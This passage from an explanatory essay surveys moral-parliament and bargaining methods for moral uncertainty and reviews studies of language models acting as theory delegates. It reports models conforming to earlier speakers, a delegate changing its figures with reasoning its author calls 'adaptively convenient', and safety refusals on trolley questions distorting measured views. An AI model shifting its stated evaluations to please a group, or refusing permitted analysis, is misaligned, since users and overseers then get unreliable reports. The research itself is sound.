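Jenny should let the two die and fund extinction risk, since she then follows each theory on the issue that matters more under that theory. But a parliament that considers only the killing can't take into account that the utilitarian delegates would concede it in return for the donation to extinction risk. It just has two equal groups that disagree, and the same thing happens when it considers only the donation. If Jenny flips a coin for each choice, the result is worth 0 on average under both theories, whereas the combination in the second row is worth 9 under both.

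If the parliament considers everything together, the delegates can make this trade. Newberry and Ord point out that the extreme version is a single session covering every choice in a person's life, which would be theoretically sound but of no practical use. They recommend using common sense about when to convene the parliament. According to Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, MEC doesn't have this problem as long as the issues are separable on every theory, because each issue's scores already reflect its stakes.

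A clinic could convene the parliament once to agree on a policy for all infections that put a partner at risk. The utilitarian delegates might then accept longer deadlines for mild infections in exchange for immediate warnings about deadly ones. But the delegates would have to anticipate which cases will come up, and any they overlook would need a separate vote.

### Bargaining without delegates

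Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the conversation with a formula from bargaining theory, the part of economics that studies how people divide the gains from cooperating. Their players are theories. Each theory i has a credence pᵢ and assigns each option x a score uᵢ(x), and dᵢ is the score on theory i of whatever happens if no agreement is reached. The solution, known as the asymmetric Nash bargaining solution, is the option with the highest product

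(u₁(x) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(x) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ)^pₙ

An option is a candidate only if it is at least as good as the disagreement outcome on every theory, and lotteries between options are allowed. The formula doesn't need a common scale for the theories. As with delegates, splitting a theory into two identical copies doesn't change the result, because the copies' exponents add up to the original one.

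When people bargain, there is usually a fact about what happens if they fail to agree. Theories don't really bargain, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have to choose a disagreement point, and they list several candidates. In the clinician's case, the choice makes a big difference:

| If there is no agreement | Scores (utilitarian, confidentiality, care) | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Each theory gets its worst available score | 0, 0, 0 | B |
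| Each theory's best option wins with a probability equal to its credence | 57, 45, 42.75 | B with 98% probability, A with 2% |
| The clinician does nothing and so keeps silent | 0, 100, 65 | C |

In the last row, the duty of confidentiality is already fully satisfied without an agreement. Any other option would be worse on that theory, which rules out every other option, so the clinician stays silent. Describing silence as "doing nothing" therefore effectively gives the confidentiality theory a veto. A similar problem affects the first row, since adding one terrible option would lower a theory's worst score. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring any option that another option beats on at least one theory and matches on all the rest.

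Like the parliament, the Nash solution tends to favour compromises, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt at first see this as an advantage. In their example, James can divide a charity budget between poverty and animal welfare, and he is very unsure how to weigh one against the other. Many people in his position feel drawn to splitting the money. If each additional pound does the same amount of good, MEC recommends giving everything to one cause, or treats all divisions as equally good. The Nash solution can recommend a split, but it treats a 60/40 split as no better than flipping a weighted coin to decide which cause gets the whole budget. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would be just as happy with the coin.

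In 2019 they tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of MEC. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they considered it an open question whether bargaining was better than a version of MEC that normalises the theories' scores. Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) explores a variant in which each theory receives a share of the person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the theories' representatives then bargain. This suits James's donation better than the clinician's decision, because the clinician has nothing to divide.

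Like MEC, the formula needs meaningful scores, which a theory like Kant's may not provide. Delegates who argue and vote can represent a theory that only ranks the options, but such delegates may struggle to judge whether a compromise is better than a lottery.

### A parliament made of models

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) proposes an AI agent that decides how to act by simulating a moral parliament. In its example, 40% of the delegates are utilitarian, 30% Kantian and 30% virtue ethicists. The utilitarians might want to replace humanity, while the Kantians would be firmly opposed. The paper presents the parliament as one safeguard among several and doesn't claim it would guarantee good behaviour.

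The online essay that proposed AI models as delegates also describes a design called the Automated Moral Parliament, in which each delegate consists of three models. A generator writes an answer that fits the delegate's theory. A modifier then rewrites the other delegates' answers to suit its own theory while trying to keep them acceptable to everyone else. An evaluator scores each finished answer from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the theory. The answer with the highest total score, weighted by the credence in each theory, wins. In training, a modifier would get a bonus for producing the winning answer only if its own evaluator still rated that answer highly enough, so that it couldn't earn the bonus by giving up its theory.

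The designers say that the delegates vote believing each option's chance of winning will be proportional to its share of the vote. But their procedure has no vote. It ends with a credence-weighted sum of scores, which makes it a form of MEC with a collaborative drafting stage, and it assumes that a score of 0.8 means the same thing from every evaluator.

The designers tested only the evaluators, using Claude, Bard and ChatGPT. They showed each model 40 moral questions with answers and human-chosen scores for duty-based ethics, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The models then scored 20 new answers on the same three theories. The sum of squared differences between the models' scores and the human ones was 2.98 for Claude, 3.39 for Bard and 3.78 for ChatGPT. The baseline totals were 4.60, 12.23 and 10.6, respectively. On average, the evaluators' error was 57.3% lower than the baseline's.

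It isn't clear what they were being compared with. The designers describe the baseline as a model that gives a single value for all three theories, but their table lists three different scores for most of Claude's baseline answers, such as 1, 0.8 and 0.9 for the answer that animals deserve rights. The table may be mislabelled, or the baseline may have been the same task without the 40 examples. In the second case, the test shows that examples help, but not whether it helps to represent the theories separately.

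In the 40 examples, the average scores were about 0.76 for duty-based ethics, 0.53 for utilitarianism and 0.80 for virtue ethics. A baseline that ignored the questions and always gave these averages would have had a total error of about 3.9 on the test, hardly worse than ChatGPT's 3.78. ChatGPT's typical error was 0.25 per score, and even Claude's was about 0.22. An error of 0.25 is 25 points on the clinician's scale. If a model scored the deadline 25 points too low on all three theories, the deadline's MEC sum would drop from 64.5 to 39.5, and silence would have the higher sum.

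### What happens when the delegates talk

Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, built ADEPT, a system in which the delegates debate each other. A single model, OpenAI's o3, plays a panel of six characters. Each has a written profile with a core principle, typical questions, criteria for deciding and arguments to avoid. The characters give opening statements, reply to each other and vote in a secret ballot. In the test case, an English hospital group expects 58 patients who need ventilators but has only 32 machines, and the panel chooses one of four fixed policies.

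Zohny ran the debate twice with six characters, replacing the Catholic bioethicist and the care ethicist with a deontologist and a legal adviser for the second run.

| Policy | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Rank by prognosis, reassess every 48 hours, allow withdrawal | 2: nurse, consequentialist | 0 |
| Rank by prognosis, break ties with a weighted lottery | 4: disability-rights advocate, Catholic bioethicist, virtue ethicist, care ethicist | 4: disability-rights advocate, legal adviser, consequentialist, nurse |
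| Rank by prognosis once, no withdrawal for another patient | 0 | 2: deontologist, virtue ethicist |
| Extra points for essential workers, allow withdrawal | 0 | 0 |

The tie-break lottery won both debates with four votes. According to the abstract, changing the panel altered the final positions of all four continuing characters, but the vote tables show that only three of them voted differently. The fourth, the disability-rights advocate, supported the lottery both times.

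The consequentialist's switch is the most informative for a moral parliament. In the first debate, it calculated that reassessing patients and moving ventilators would save roughly 6 to 9 more lives than policies without reassessment. In the second, it counted lawsuits, harm to staff and the loss of public trust, and concluded that these outweighed the extra survivors. It didn't explain where the new figures came from, and Zohny describes the reasoning as "adaptively convenient".

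Delegates in Newberry and Ord's parliament vote for a compromise only when it is a good deal for their theory, and the theory's evaluation of the options stays the same. The utilitarian delegates who agree to the clinician's deadline still think that telling now is worth 100. ADEPT's consequentialist, however, changed its evaluation. This could be legitimate, because a consequentialist should care about public trust and may have overlooked it the first time. But if the model is only drifting towards the prevailing view in the debate, the utilitarian scores depend on which other delegates are present, and utilitarianism no longer has the influence that its credence should give it.

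Two debates aren't enough to tell which of these happened. Zohny ran each panel only once, with a setting that makes the model's output vary from run to run, so the votes might have differed even if the panels had been identical. Zohny also raises the possibility that the lottery won twice because o3 itself prefers solutions that seem fair and uncontroversial. In that case, the six votes wouldn't be independent, regardless of the delegates' profiles.

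ADEPT's characters proposed changes to the policies, as delegates in a parliament should. The nurse, for instance, suggested a longer trial on the ventilator, with adjustments for disabled patients. But the ballot included only the original four policies, so the panel couldn't adopt any of these changes. The characters didn't bargain over votes either, and each had one vote regardless of how plausible its theory was.

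Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested on a much larger scale whether the format of a debate affects the result. They took 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing the posts on which commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then debated who was to blame, for up to four rounds. In the parallel format, the models answered at the same time and then saw each other's answers. In the sequential format, they took turns, each seeing the earlier answers. The researchers ran more than 30,000 debates, including tests with open-source models.

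In parallel debates, GPT-4.1 almost never changed its initial verdict. It did so in 0.6% of cases against Gemini, which changed its own in 41.2%, and in 3.1% of cases against Claude, which changed its own in 28.2%. In sequential debates, however, GPT-4.1 was the most conformist of the three models. It agreed with Claude within one round almost 90% of the time when Claude spoke first, but only about 40% of the time when GPT-4.1 did. Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to the debates and estimated that each earlier vote for a verdict in the same round multiplied the odds that GPT-4.1 would choose it by 9.2. The figure was 5.2 for Gemini and about 1 for Claude, so earlier votes in the round had essentially no effect on Claude.

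Effects of this size could easily decide the clinician's case. Suppose the utilitarian and confidentiality delegates vote for their favourite options and the 20 care delegates vote last. Telling now wins 65 to 35 if the care delegates copy the utilitarians, and silence wins 55 to 45 if they copy the defenders of confidentiality. In both cases the deadline, the option the care delegates favour, gets no votes.

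However, the study doesn't directly test a parliament, because the models didn't represent theories. Sachdeva and van Nuenen told them to find the correct verdict and to change their minds if necessary, but not just to reach agreement. Someone looking for the truth can sensibly change their mind after hearing a good argument, but a delegate's job is to represent a theory. When the researchers told the models to focus on convincing their opponent, the models changed their verdicts less often and reached agreement less often. The researchers also note that newer models, which reason before answering, have surpassed the ones they used.

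A secret ballot like ADEPT's prevents delegates from copying each other's votes, but the first speaker in the debate can still sway them. Using the same model for every delegate prevents a model that rarely changes its position from prevailing over one that changes easily, but then all the delegates share that model's leanings.

### Getting a compromise onto the ballot

None of these systems tested whether models can strike the kind of deal that leads to the deadline. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) provides the closest evidence, using games with numerical payoffs in place of moral theories. A language model played three representatives, each told to get the best result for its own group. One publicly requested a plan, another chose a single plan to put to a vote, and then all three voted. If anyone voted no, every group received a fallback payoff.

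In one game, the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 points to the three groups. The second representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The first representative instead proposed one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second voted against it, and everyone got the fallback. The first representative could have proposed a plan worth 57, 47 and 50, which was better for all three groups than the fallback and better for its own group than the plan the second had requested.

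This was the usual pattern. Ali ran 60 such games with Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model, and in every one the representative who stood to lose requested a plan that would have benefited everyone. Only 6 games ended with such a plan. When Ali also showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. Choosing at random would have done about as well, because two of the four plans in each game benefited everyone. The voters were much more reliable. Across both conditions, they approved all 37 plans that benefited everyone, and the representative facing a loss rejected all 83 others.

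The voting rule also mattered. In earlier games with GPT-4.1, Ali compared majority voting with unanimity in 12 conflicts, each played under two conditions. Under majority voting, 15 of 24 proposals passed, and all 15 left one group worse off than the fallback. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited everyone.

The clinician's case has the same structure if the sincere lottery is the fallback. Telling now is better than the lottery according to one theory, silence is better according to two, and the deadline is better according to all three. If a confidentiality delegate controls the ballot and a majority is enough, that delegate can propose silence. Care delegates will also support it because they value silence at 65 and the lottery at 42.75, so it passes with 55 votes. If every group has to agree, silence fails and only the deadline can pass. A unanimity rule also lets the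 delegates of a theory with a credence of 0.01 block every proposal, which is far more influence than that credence justifies.

Ali's games had known payoffs and a short list of plans, and the representatives couldn't bargain freely. A real parliament of models would have to estimate the payoffs from its theories and might invent better options. But the part the model did badly is also the easiest to automate, because a program can list every option that beats the lottery on all the theories and put those options to the vote.

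## How faithfully do current models argue from an assigned theory?

A program can find the options that beat the lottery on every theory only if it has the scores each theory would give. MEC and the Borda count have the same requirement. The clinician's table supplied the correct scores, but a real clinic would have to get them from a model, and a model can write a thoughtful utilitarian argument while being wrong about what utilitarianism favours.

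### What the rules need from an answer

The rules use each theory's ranking, the strength of its preferences, its absolute prohibitions and its points of indifference, but they ignore most of what makes an argument good. They also assume that the theories' answers are independent of one another.

Every rule uses at least part of the ranking, and MEC and the bargaining formula also use how strong the preferences are. A model that gave the clinician's utilitarian deadline 90 points instead of 60 would get the ranking right but treat the delay as almost harmless to the partner.

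An absolute prohibition holds no matter how much good would come from breaking it. The clinician's duty of confidentiality isn't absolute, since setting a deadline gets 50 points even though it ends in disclosure. A stricter version would forbid both telling now and setting a deadline. Raising the number of people the infection threatens from one to ten, or higher, would reveal which version a model is arguing from. A strict defender of confidentiality would still keep silent, but someone who only gives it a lot of weight would disclose at some point.

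A theory is indifferent between two options when it ranks them exactly equal. The Borda count went wrong when the clinician's list included two equally good deadlines, and the correction for ties works only if the model reports them. A model may instead write that both options are defensible, which could mean that the theory ranks them equally or that the model can't tell which is better. Slightly improving one option can distinguish these cases, because the improvement breaks an exact tie but usually leaves a hard choice hard.

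Answers are independent if each depends on the assigned theory and the facts, not on a view the model brings to every theory. Independent answers can still agree, as utilitarians and Kantians do about most murders. But if the default view of the clinician's model pushes both the utilitarian and the care ethics answers towards silence, the rule counts one opinion as support from two theories.

### What MoReBench's scores measure

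*MoReBench* comes closest to directly testing how models reason from an assigned theory. It covers five theories, with 30 scenarios for each. Two are theories of moral agreement. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject, and David Gauthier's contractarianism asks which rules self-interested people would agree to. For each scenario, an expert in moral philosophy wrote a rubric of at least 20 criteria based only on the assigned theory, with weights from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for an essential point. GPT-oss-120b, a language model, then checked which criteria each response met.

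The average scores across 14 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were 65.9 for Kantian ethics, 64.8 for act utilitarianism, 58.0 for virtue ethics and 56.7 for Gauthier's theory. *MoReBench* suggests that the models may do better on the first two because academic writing discusses them more, or as a side effect of training on people's preferences. But each theory had its own scenarios and rubrics, so the experts may also have set a higher standard for Gauthier's theory than for Kant's.

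Scores varied much more between models than between theories. On virtue ethics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9 and Qwen3-235B scored 74.7. On Gauthier's theory, scores ranged from 27.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 72.2 for Qwen3-235B. A clinic that wants faithful answers would therefore have to test the model it plans to use.

It's easy to read too much into these scores. Suppose an expert wrote a four-item utilitarian rubric for the clinician's case, and a model's response did the following:

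| Criterion | Weight | Does the response do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the danger to the partner | +3 | Yes |
| Considers whether other patients will start avoiding the clinic | +2 | Yes |
| Compares total well-being under all three options | +3 | No |
| Treats privacy as valuable in itself | −2 | No |

The response earns 5 points for the criteria it meets and 2 for avoiding the fault, which is 7 out of a possible 10, or 70 on the scale that *MoReBench* describes. Yet it could end by recommending silence, the option that the utilitarian theory ranks last. A short response that correctly recommended telling now, with little explanation, could score much lower. (The formula printed in the paper runs from −1 to 1 and would give this response 0.4, so the averages are more useful for comparing models than as percentages.)

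*MoReBench* checked that the rubrics for its main scenarios didn't favour one conclusion. Two groups of experts wrote high-quality answers arguing for opposite choices in 30 cases, and the two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55. This neutrality is sensible for dilemmas that have no agreed solution, but it means the scores can't show whether a model ranked the options correctly. The rubrics for the five theories may be less neutral, because each expert wrote from one theory, but a single score still mixes the quality of the reasoning with the choice.

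The same experts' answers suggest that a score in the 60s isn't poor, but those answers were only about 500 words long, and longer responses have more chances to meet criteria.

The clinic's software would use only a model's final answer, but the main results grade its thinking, the text it produces before answering. For the closed models, this text is usually only a summary. Scores for the thinking and the final answers had a correlation of 0.47 after correcting for length and 0.21 without the correction, and neither was statistically significant. On the main scenarios, the models also met fewer than half of the criteria about weighing moral considerations against each other. A model that does this badly when it can use any theory may also struggle to say how strongly a particular theory prefers one option.

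### Changing the words of the question

A theory's row in the clinician's table should stay the same when someone rewords the prompt without changing its meaning. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (*Incoherent by Design?*, 2026) looked for contradictions between a model's answers to related prompts. They used three fairly small models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and four scenarios. In one, a dying woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her he is at the grocery store. For each scenario, they wrote three prompts that emphasised duties, three consequences and three character. They translated the answers into formal logic, with help from Google's Gemini models, and compared them in pairs.

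The paper's headline contradiction rate of up to 78% comes from the duty-based prompts about the dying mother, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. Across all four scenarios, the rates calculated from its tables are 25% for duty-based prompts, 19% for utilitarian prompts and 8% for virtue ethics, with 19 of 108 pairs conflicting in total. The paper prints overall averages of 22% for utilitarianism and about 14% for virtue ethics, which don't match the individual results.

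Even the lower rates may overstate the problem. One duty-based prompt describes the lie as a violation of the universal duty to tell the truth, while another criticises telling the truth for neglecting the duty to protect a vulnerable person. The duties differ, so a careful defender of duties might give each prompt a different answer. In the paper's worked example, Llama describes the situation as complex in both answers and gives no firm verdict. In one answer the verdict depends on motives and consequences, and in the other on weighing honesty against harm. Nokhiz and her co-authors count this as a conflict, but many people would find the two answers compatible.

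The prompts also never name a theory. Nokhiz and colleagues left the names out so that a label wouldn't influence the model, but this means they tested responses to a moral hint, not to an assigned theory. One utilitarian prompt suggested that small rural libraries would gain more from extra money than busy city branches. Llama agreed, but its reasons included social justice and the inherent value of each person's access to information, which a utilitarian would care about only as far as they affected well-being. This would be leakage if the model had been told to argue as a utilitarian, but it had no instruction to leave other values out.

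Wording can also cause refusals that look like moral views. In the trolley problem, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push someone into the trolley's path. An earlier study found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers to these cases than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the comparison with four OpenAI models and varied the prompts. In the trolley case, GPT-4o gave few utilitarian answers because questions of the form "Should I...?" triggered safety refusals. When the prompt asked whether diverting the trolley was morally permissible, all four models gave utilitarian answers.

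The footbridge result was more robust. The reasoning models tended to be more utilitarian across the different wordings, but they still often refused to answer or gave non-utilitarian answers.

Himmelreich tested the models' own views without assigning a theory, but models might still refuse when assigned one. A refusal to advise the clinician to tell the partner isn't an argument for silence. If the clinic's software recorded that refusal as a utilitarian score of 0 for telling now, the score would reflect the model's caution rather than how utilitarianism evaluates telling.

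### Priming with duties and with consequences

Philosophy Bench (2026), a benchmark by Benedict Brady, measures how much instructions can change the responses of larger and more recent models. In one of its 100 scenarios, a doctor wants to bypass the protocol of a cancer study to enrol a minor. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, three models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) decide by majority vote whether each response leans towards duties or consequences.

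The models start from different default views. Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that would violate a duty-based principle, while xAI's Grok 4.2 carried out many requests that other models refused. If these defaults leak into the assigned arguments, the direction of the bias would depend on which model the clinic used.

Brady then primed the models through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. Priming with duties made them much more sceptical of arguments from consequences, while priming with consequences had a weaker effect in the other direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted the most.

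If the same is true when a model has to argue from a theory, its utilitarian answers will contain more of its default view than its duty-based answers will. Because the leakage would differ between theories, the clinic couldn't correct for it by adjusting every row of the table equally.

But a simpler explanation is that duty priming mostly makes models refuse more often. Models are already trained to refuse harmful requests, and refusing a questionable request looks like respect for a duty. Gemini's refusal rate rose after moral priming of either kind, which fits this explanation. The Decoder doesn't give the size of the shifts, so it's unclear how much of them refusals could explain. The judges also come from three of the four companies whose models Brady tested, and may share the habits they are judging.

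Moreover, a model can become more concerned with duties in general without applying the one that the clinician's second row requires.

### Looking inside the models

If a model represented each theory separately, its answers for different theories might be more independent. Some researchers have therefore examined models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from these numbers.

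Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained probes on six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using the five parts of the ETHICS dataset: duty-based ethics, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and common sense. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe predicted the correct label for 95% of the virtue examples and 84% of the utilitarian ones. The researchers then tested each probe on the other parts. A probe trained on duty-based ethics correctly labeled 67% of the virtue examples, but one trained on common sense correctly labeled only 51% of the justice examples, about as good as guessing.

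A model with one general sense of good and bad would probably have produced more even results. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models represent the theories differently but with a lot of overlap. Their own later checks weaken this conclusion. The probes' predictions on paraphrased scenarios had only a low correlation with their predictions on the originals. Pushing a model's activations in the direction that a probe had found changed whether the model preferred the answer labelled A or B, but didn't make it more accurate. The probes had probably learned, at least in part, how each section of ETHICS is written.

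Xu and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between the duty-based and utilitarian probes predicts unstable answers. Their conflict score is

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u)

where p_d and p_u are the two probes' predicted probabilities and c = 2|p − 0.5| is a probe's confidence. If the probes predict 0.9 and 0.2, their confidences are 0.8 and 0.6, and the score is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If the second probe predicts 0.5, its confidence is 0 and so is the score. The researchers had each model answer the same prompts ten times and found that its choices varied more when the score was high. The correlation was 0.36 for Mistral-7B, 0.29 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B.

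Xu and colleagues acknowledge that hard scenarios might cause both the disagreement and the instability. But if the disagreement itself contributes to the instability, that is a problem for the clinic, because answers would be least stable in the cases where the theories disagree, which are the ones that need an aggregation rule.

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, studied a narrower question in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt asked whether an action was acceptable, based on either a social rule or the effects on the people involved. Shi found one direction in the activations that tracked this framing and another that tracked whether the correct verdict was to permit or prohibit the action. The two were almost unrelated, with correlations below 0.04 in all three models. This is mildly encouraging, because if the directions had been the same, asking a model to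 think about consequences might just have made it more or less permissive.

Shi doesn't claim that the models were reasoning from theories, and writes that a model that separates the two kinds of prompt has "distinguished two ways of being asked, not adopted a moral theory". On 32 newly worded questions, the probe identified the framing 59% of the time, compared with 75% for a simple keyword search.

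The same study includes a test more directly relevant to an aggregation rule. Shi wrote ten pairs of questions, each pair about a scenario in which the rule and the consequences lead to opposite verdicts. The model was right on 4 of the 10 rule-based questions and 8 of the 10 consequence-based ones, or 12 out of 20. A model that gave the same verdict on both questions in every pair would be right on exactly 10. The model's answers therefore followed the assigned perspective hardly better than if it had ignored it, although ten pairs are too few to be sure, and larger models may do better.

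Shi's small model did better with consequences, the models in Philosophy Bench responded more strongly to duties, and the models in *MoReBench* scored about the same on Kantian ethics and utilitarianism. These results don't contradict each other, because the three tests measured different things, but there is no good basis yet for assuming that models represent one theory more faithfully than another.

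*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) is the only one of these studies to assign care ethics, the clinician's third theory, but it had a different goal. It trained Google's Gemma-4 4B to argue from five theories, using the model's own judgments of which arguments were better. After training, 86% of the tracked features of the model's writing style had changed in the same direction under all five theories. Under Kantian prompts, its use of Kantian vocabulary fell from 21.9 to 18.9 words per thousand. Vocabulary is only a rough sign of fidelity, since a good Kantian argument doesn't need many Kantian terms, but the training didn't reward the model for arguing more like a Kantian.

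The trained model was also more consistent. On difficult dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. A clinic could therefore get the same answer to every version of its utilitarian prompt, even if utilitarianism doesn't support that answer.

### Which properties researchers have measured

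| What the rules need | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Shi's ten pairs of opposite verdicts | Rankings of three or more options under a named theory |
| Strength of preferences | The evaluator test in *Automated Parliaments* | Checks of scores for options against gambles |
| Absolute prohibitions | Opus 4.7's compliance rate in Philosophy Bench | Tests that assign a prohibition and raise the stakes |
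| Indifference | None of these studies | Any test that separates a tie from hesitation |
| Independence | The uneven effect of priming in Philosophy Bench | An estimate of leakage for each theory |

The evidence on strength of preferences is indirect. The evaluators in *Automated Parliaments* scored how well a written answer fitted a theory, not how much better one option is than another.

The figure for absolute prohibitions is also hard to interpret. Opus 4.7 complied with about a quarter of the requests that would violate a duty-based principle, so it doesn't seem to treat all such principles as absolute, though it may have judged that a principle didn't apply to a particular case. The figure also describes Opus's default behaviour, and a model that makes exceptions to its own principles could still accurately describe a theory that allows no exceptions.

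MFT is the easiest rule to test. An expert could decide which option a theory ranks first in each of a set of cases, and researchers could count how often the model picks the same option. *MoReBench* already has the experts and the scenarios for this.

The models in *MoReBench* date from 2025, and the newest large models in Philosophy Bench had come out by May 2026. Later models may follow an assigned theory more closely, but these benchmarks wouldn't show whether they can fill in the clinician's table, because neither requires a model to rank or score the options.

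## How do unfaithful answers change the decision?

None of the fidelity tests estimates how much of a model's utilitarian or care-ethical answer comes from its default view. We can still calculate how much leakage would change the clinician's decision, which is about one sixth under MEC.

### The default view as an extra theory

The simplest way to represent leakage is as a mixture. Write cᵢ for the credence in theory i and λᵢ for the leakage in its answer, from 0 if the answer is perfectly faithful to 1 if it ignores the theory. The model then reports

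reported score = (1 − λᵢ) × true score + λᵢ × default score

This is a deliberately simple model, made up for the clinician's case and not a published result. Multiplying each theory's reported score by its credence and adding them up gives

Σ cᵢ(1 − λᵢ) × (true score on theory i) + (Σ cᵢλᵢ) × (default score)

The weights still sum to 1, but each theory's weight falls from cᵢ to cᵢ(1 − λᵢ). The default view gets the remainder, Σ cᵢλᵢ. The default view therefore affects the sum as a fourth theory with that credence would, although nobody has any credence in it.

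Suppose the leakage is 20% in every answer. The three theories then have weights of 0.36, 0.28 and 0.16, and the default view has 0.20. The deadline scores 55.6 and silence scores 58.4, so the clinician keeps silent. If every answer has leakage λ, the deadline scores 16.5 − 96.5λ points more than silence, and the two tie when λ is about 17%.

Leakage does more damage in some rows than in others. If it differs between theories, the deadline's lead is

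16.5 − 63 × (utilitarian leakage) − 10.5 × (confidentiality leakage) − 23 × (care leakage)

Each multiplier is the theory's credence times the distance between its preference and the default's. The utilitarian theory prefers the deadline to silence by 60 points and the default view prefers silence by 80, so they are 140 points apart and the multiplier is 0.45 × 140 = 63. Leakage of 26% in the utilitarian answer alone would be enough to change the decision, compared with 72% in the care answer alone. Leakage in the confidentiality answer can't change the decision by itself, because that theory already prefers silence. The Philosophy Bench results weakly suggested that utilitarian answers leak more than duty-based ones, which would be a problem for the clinic because leakage in the utilitarian answer matters most.

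The average leakage can therefore be misleading. Suppose leakage is 10% in the utilitarian and confidentiality answers and 60% in the care answer. The default view again has a weight of 0.20, but the weight of care ethics drops from 0.20 to 0.08. Silence wins by 56.7 to 52.05, a wider margin than with 20% leakage in every answer.

We don't know whether real leakage is this large, but studies of role play make it plausible. In *ANIMASK* (2026), language models played characters from books and scripts, each with a detailed profile of traits, relationships and goals. In three choices out of four, the model's default action was already something the character would accept. In one out of six, the model stuck to its default where the character would have pushed harder. That is close to 17%, but it is a share of choices, not of a score, so it can't be used as an estimate of λ.

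*ANIMASK* also found that when the model and the character diverged, the model was more cautious. The mixture above doesn't capture this, because it applies the same leakage to every option. A cautious model might score the deadline and silence faithfully and mark down only telling now, because it seems drastic. If the utilitarian score for telling now fell from 100 to 50 and nothing else changed, MEC would still favor the deadline, but MFT would switch from telling now to the deadline.

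### Rankings, prohibitions and deals

Leakage changes a ranking only when it is large enough to swap two options. With 20% leakage in every answer, all three theories still rank the options correctly, so the Borda count still selects the deadline. At about 30%, the care answer ranks silence above the deadline, and the Borda count then selects silence.

| Rule | No leakage | 20% in every answer | 10%, 10% and 60% |
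|---|---|---|---|
| MFT | A | A | A |
| MFO | A | A | C |
| Borda count | B | B | C |
| MEC | B | C | C |

MFT is the most robust here because it uses only the utilitarian answer, and telling now stays first in that answer until half of it is leakage. But using only that answer means ignoring the other 55% of the clinician's credence.

Prohibitions behave differently, because a yes-or-no verdict can't be partly wrong. The stricter duty of confidentiality, for example, forbids both telling now and setting a deadline, so it scores them 0. With 20% leakage, the deadline's reported score is 4, and software that treats only a 0 as forbidden would allow it. A cautious model could also add a prohibition to a theory that has none, for example by writing a utilitarian answer that rules out any disclosure without consent. If the procedure drops every option that some theory forbids, one such mistake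 eliminates the option, however small the credence in that theory. Suppose each of the three answers has a 10% chance of wrongly forbidding telling now. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 27%. If a single habit of the model causes all of them, the chance is only 10%, but then all three theories appear to forbid the option.

Leakage can upset a parliament's deals more easily than it changes the decision reached by the sum. The clinician's utilitarian delegates preferred the deadline to the lottery by only 60 to 57. With leakage λ, they value the deadline at 60 − 40λ and the lottery at 57 − 18λ, so they prefer the lottery once λ exceeds about 14%. A program that proposes only options that beat the lottery on every theory would then have nothing to propose.

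### Drift during a debate

Leakage can grow when delegates talk to each other. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024), models argued as Republicans and Democrats about gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. After each round, the agents rated the severity of the problem from 0 to 10. A third agent, told only that it was an American, represented the model's default view. Its ratings stayed stable while the partisans' ratings moved towards them, mostly in the first round. The same drift occurred without the third agent, and even when two Republicans debated each other.

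Taubenfeld and colleagues then trained one of the models further on answers written from one party's perspective. The agents' instructions stayed the same, but their views now converged on the new default. This is good evidence that the default caused the drift, although the models, GPT-3.5 and two small open ones, are now old. A later study with other models, *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), found that Republican agents shifted more than Democrat ones. With uneven drift in a moral parliament, some theories would lose more influence than others.

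A small drift per round would be enough to change the outcome. Suppose each delegate starts with 10% leakage and each round moves it 5% of the remaining distance to the default view, a figure invented for illustration. Leakage is 14.5% after one round, which breaks the deal on the deadline, and 18.8% after two, which changes the MEC result. The clinic could avoid this by collecting every theory's scores before the debate and using the debate only to draft new options.

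The group may also drift away from the view the model gives when asked alone. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had copies of the same model discuss moral dilemmas in pairs or threes, without assigning them any theory. All six models tested became more accepting of directly harming one person to help several others than they had been alone, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Dilemmas involving indirect harm showed no significant change. Anyone who measures a model's default by asking a single copy may therefore subtract the wrong baseline from a debate's result.

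### Why more theories may not help

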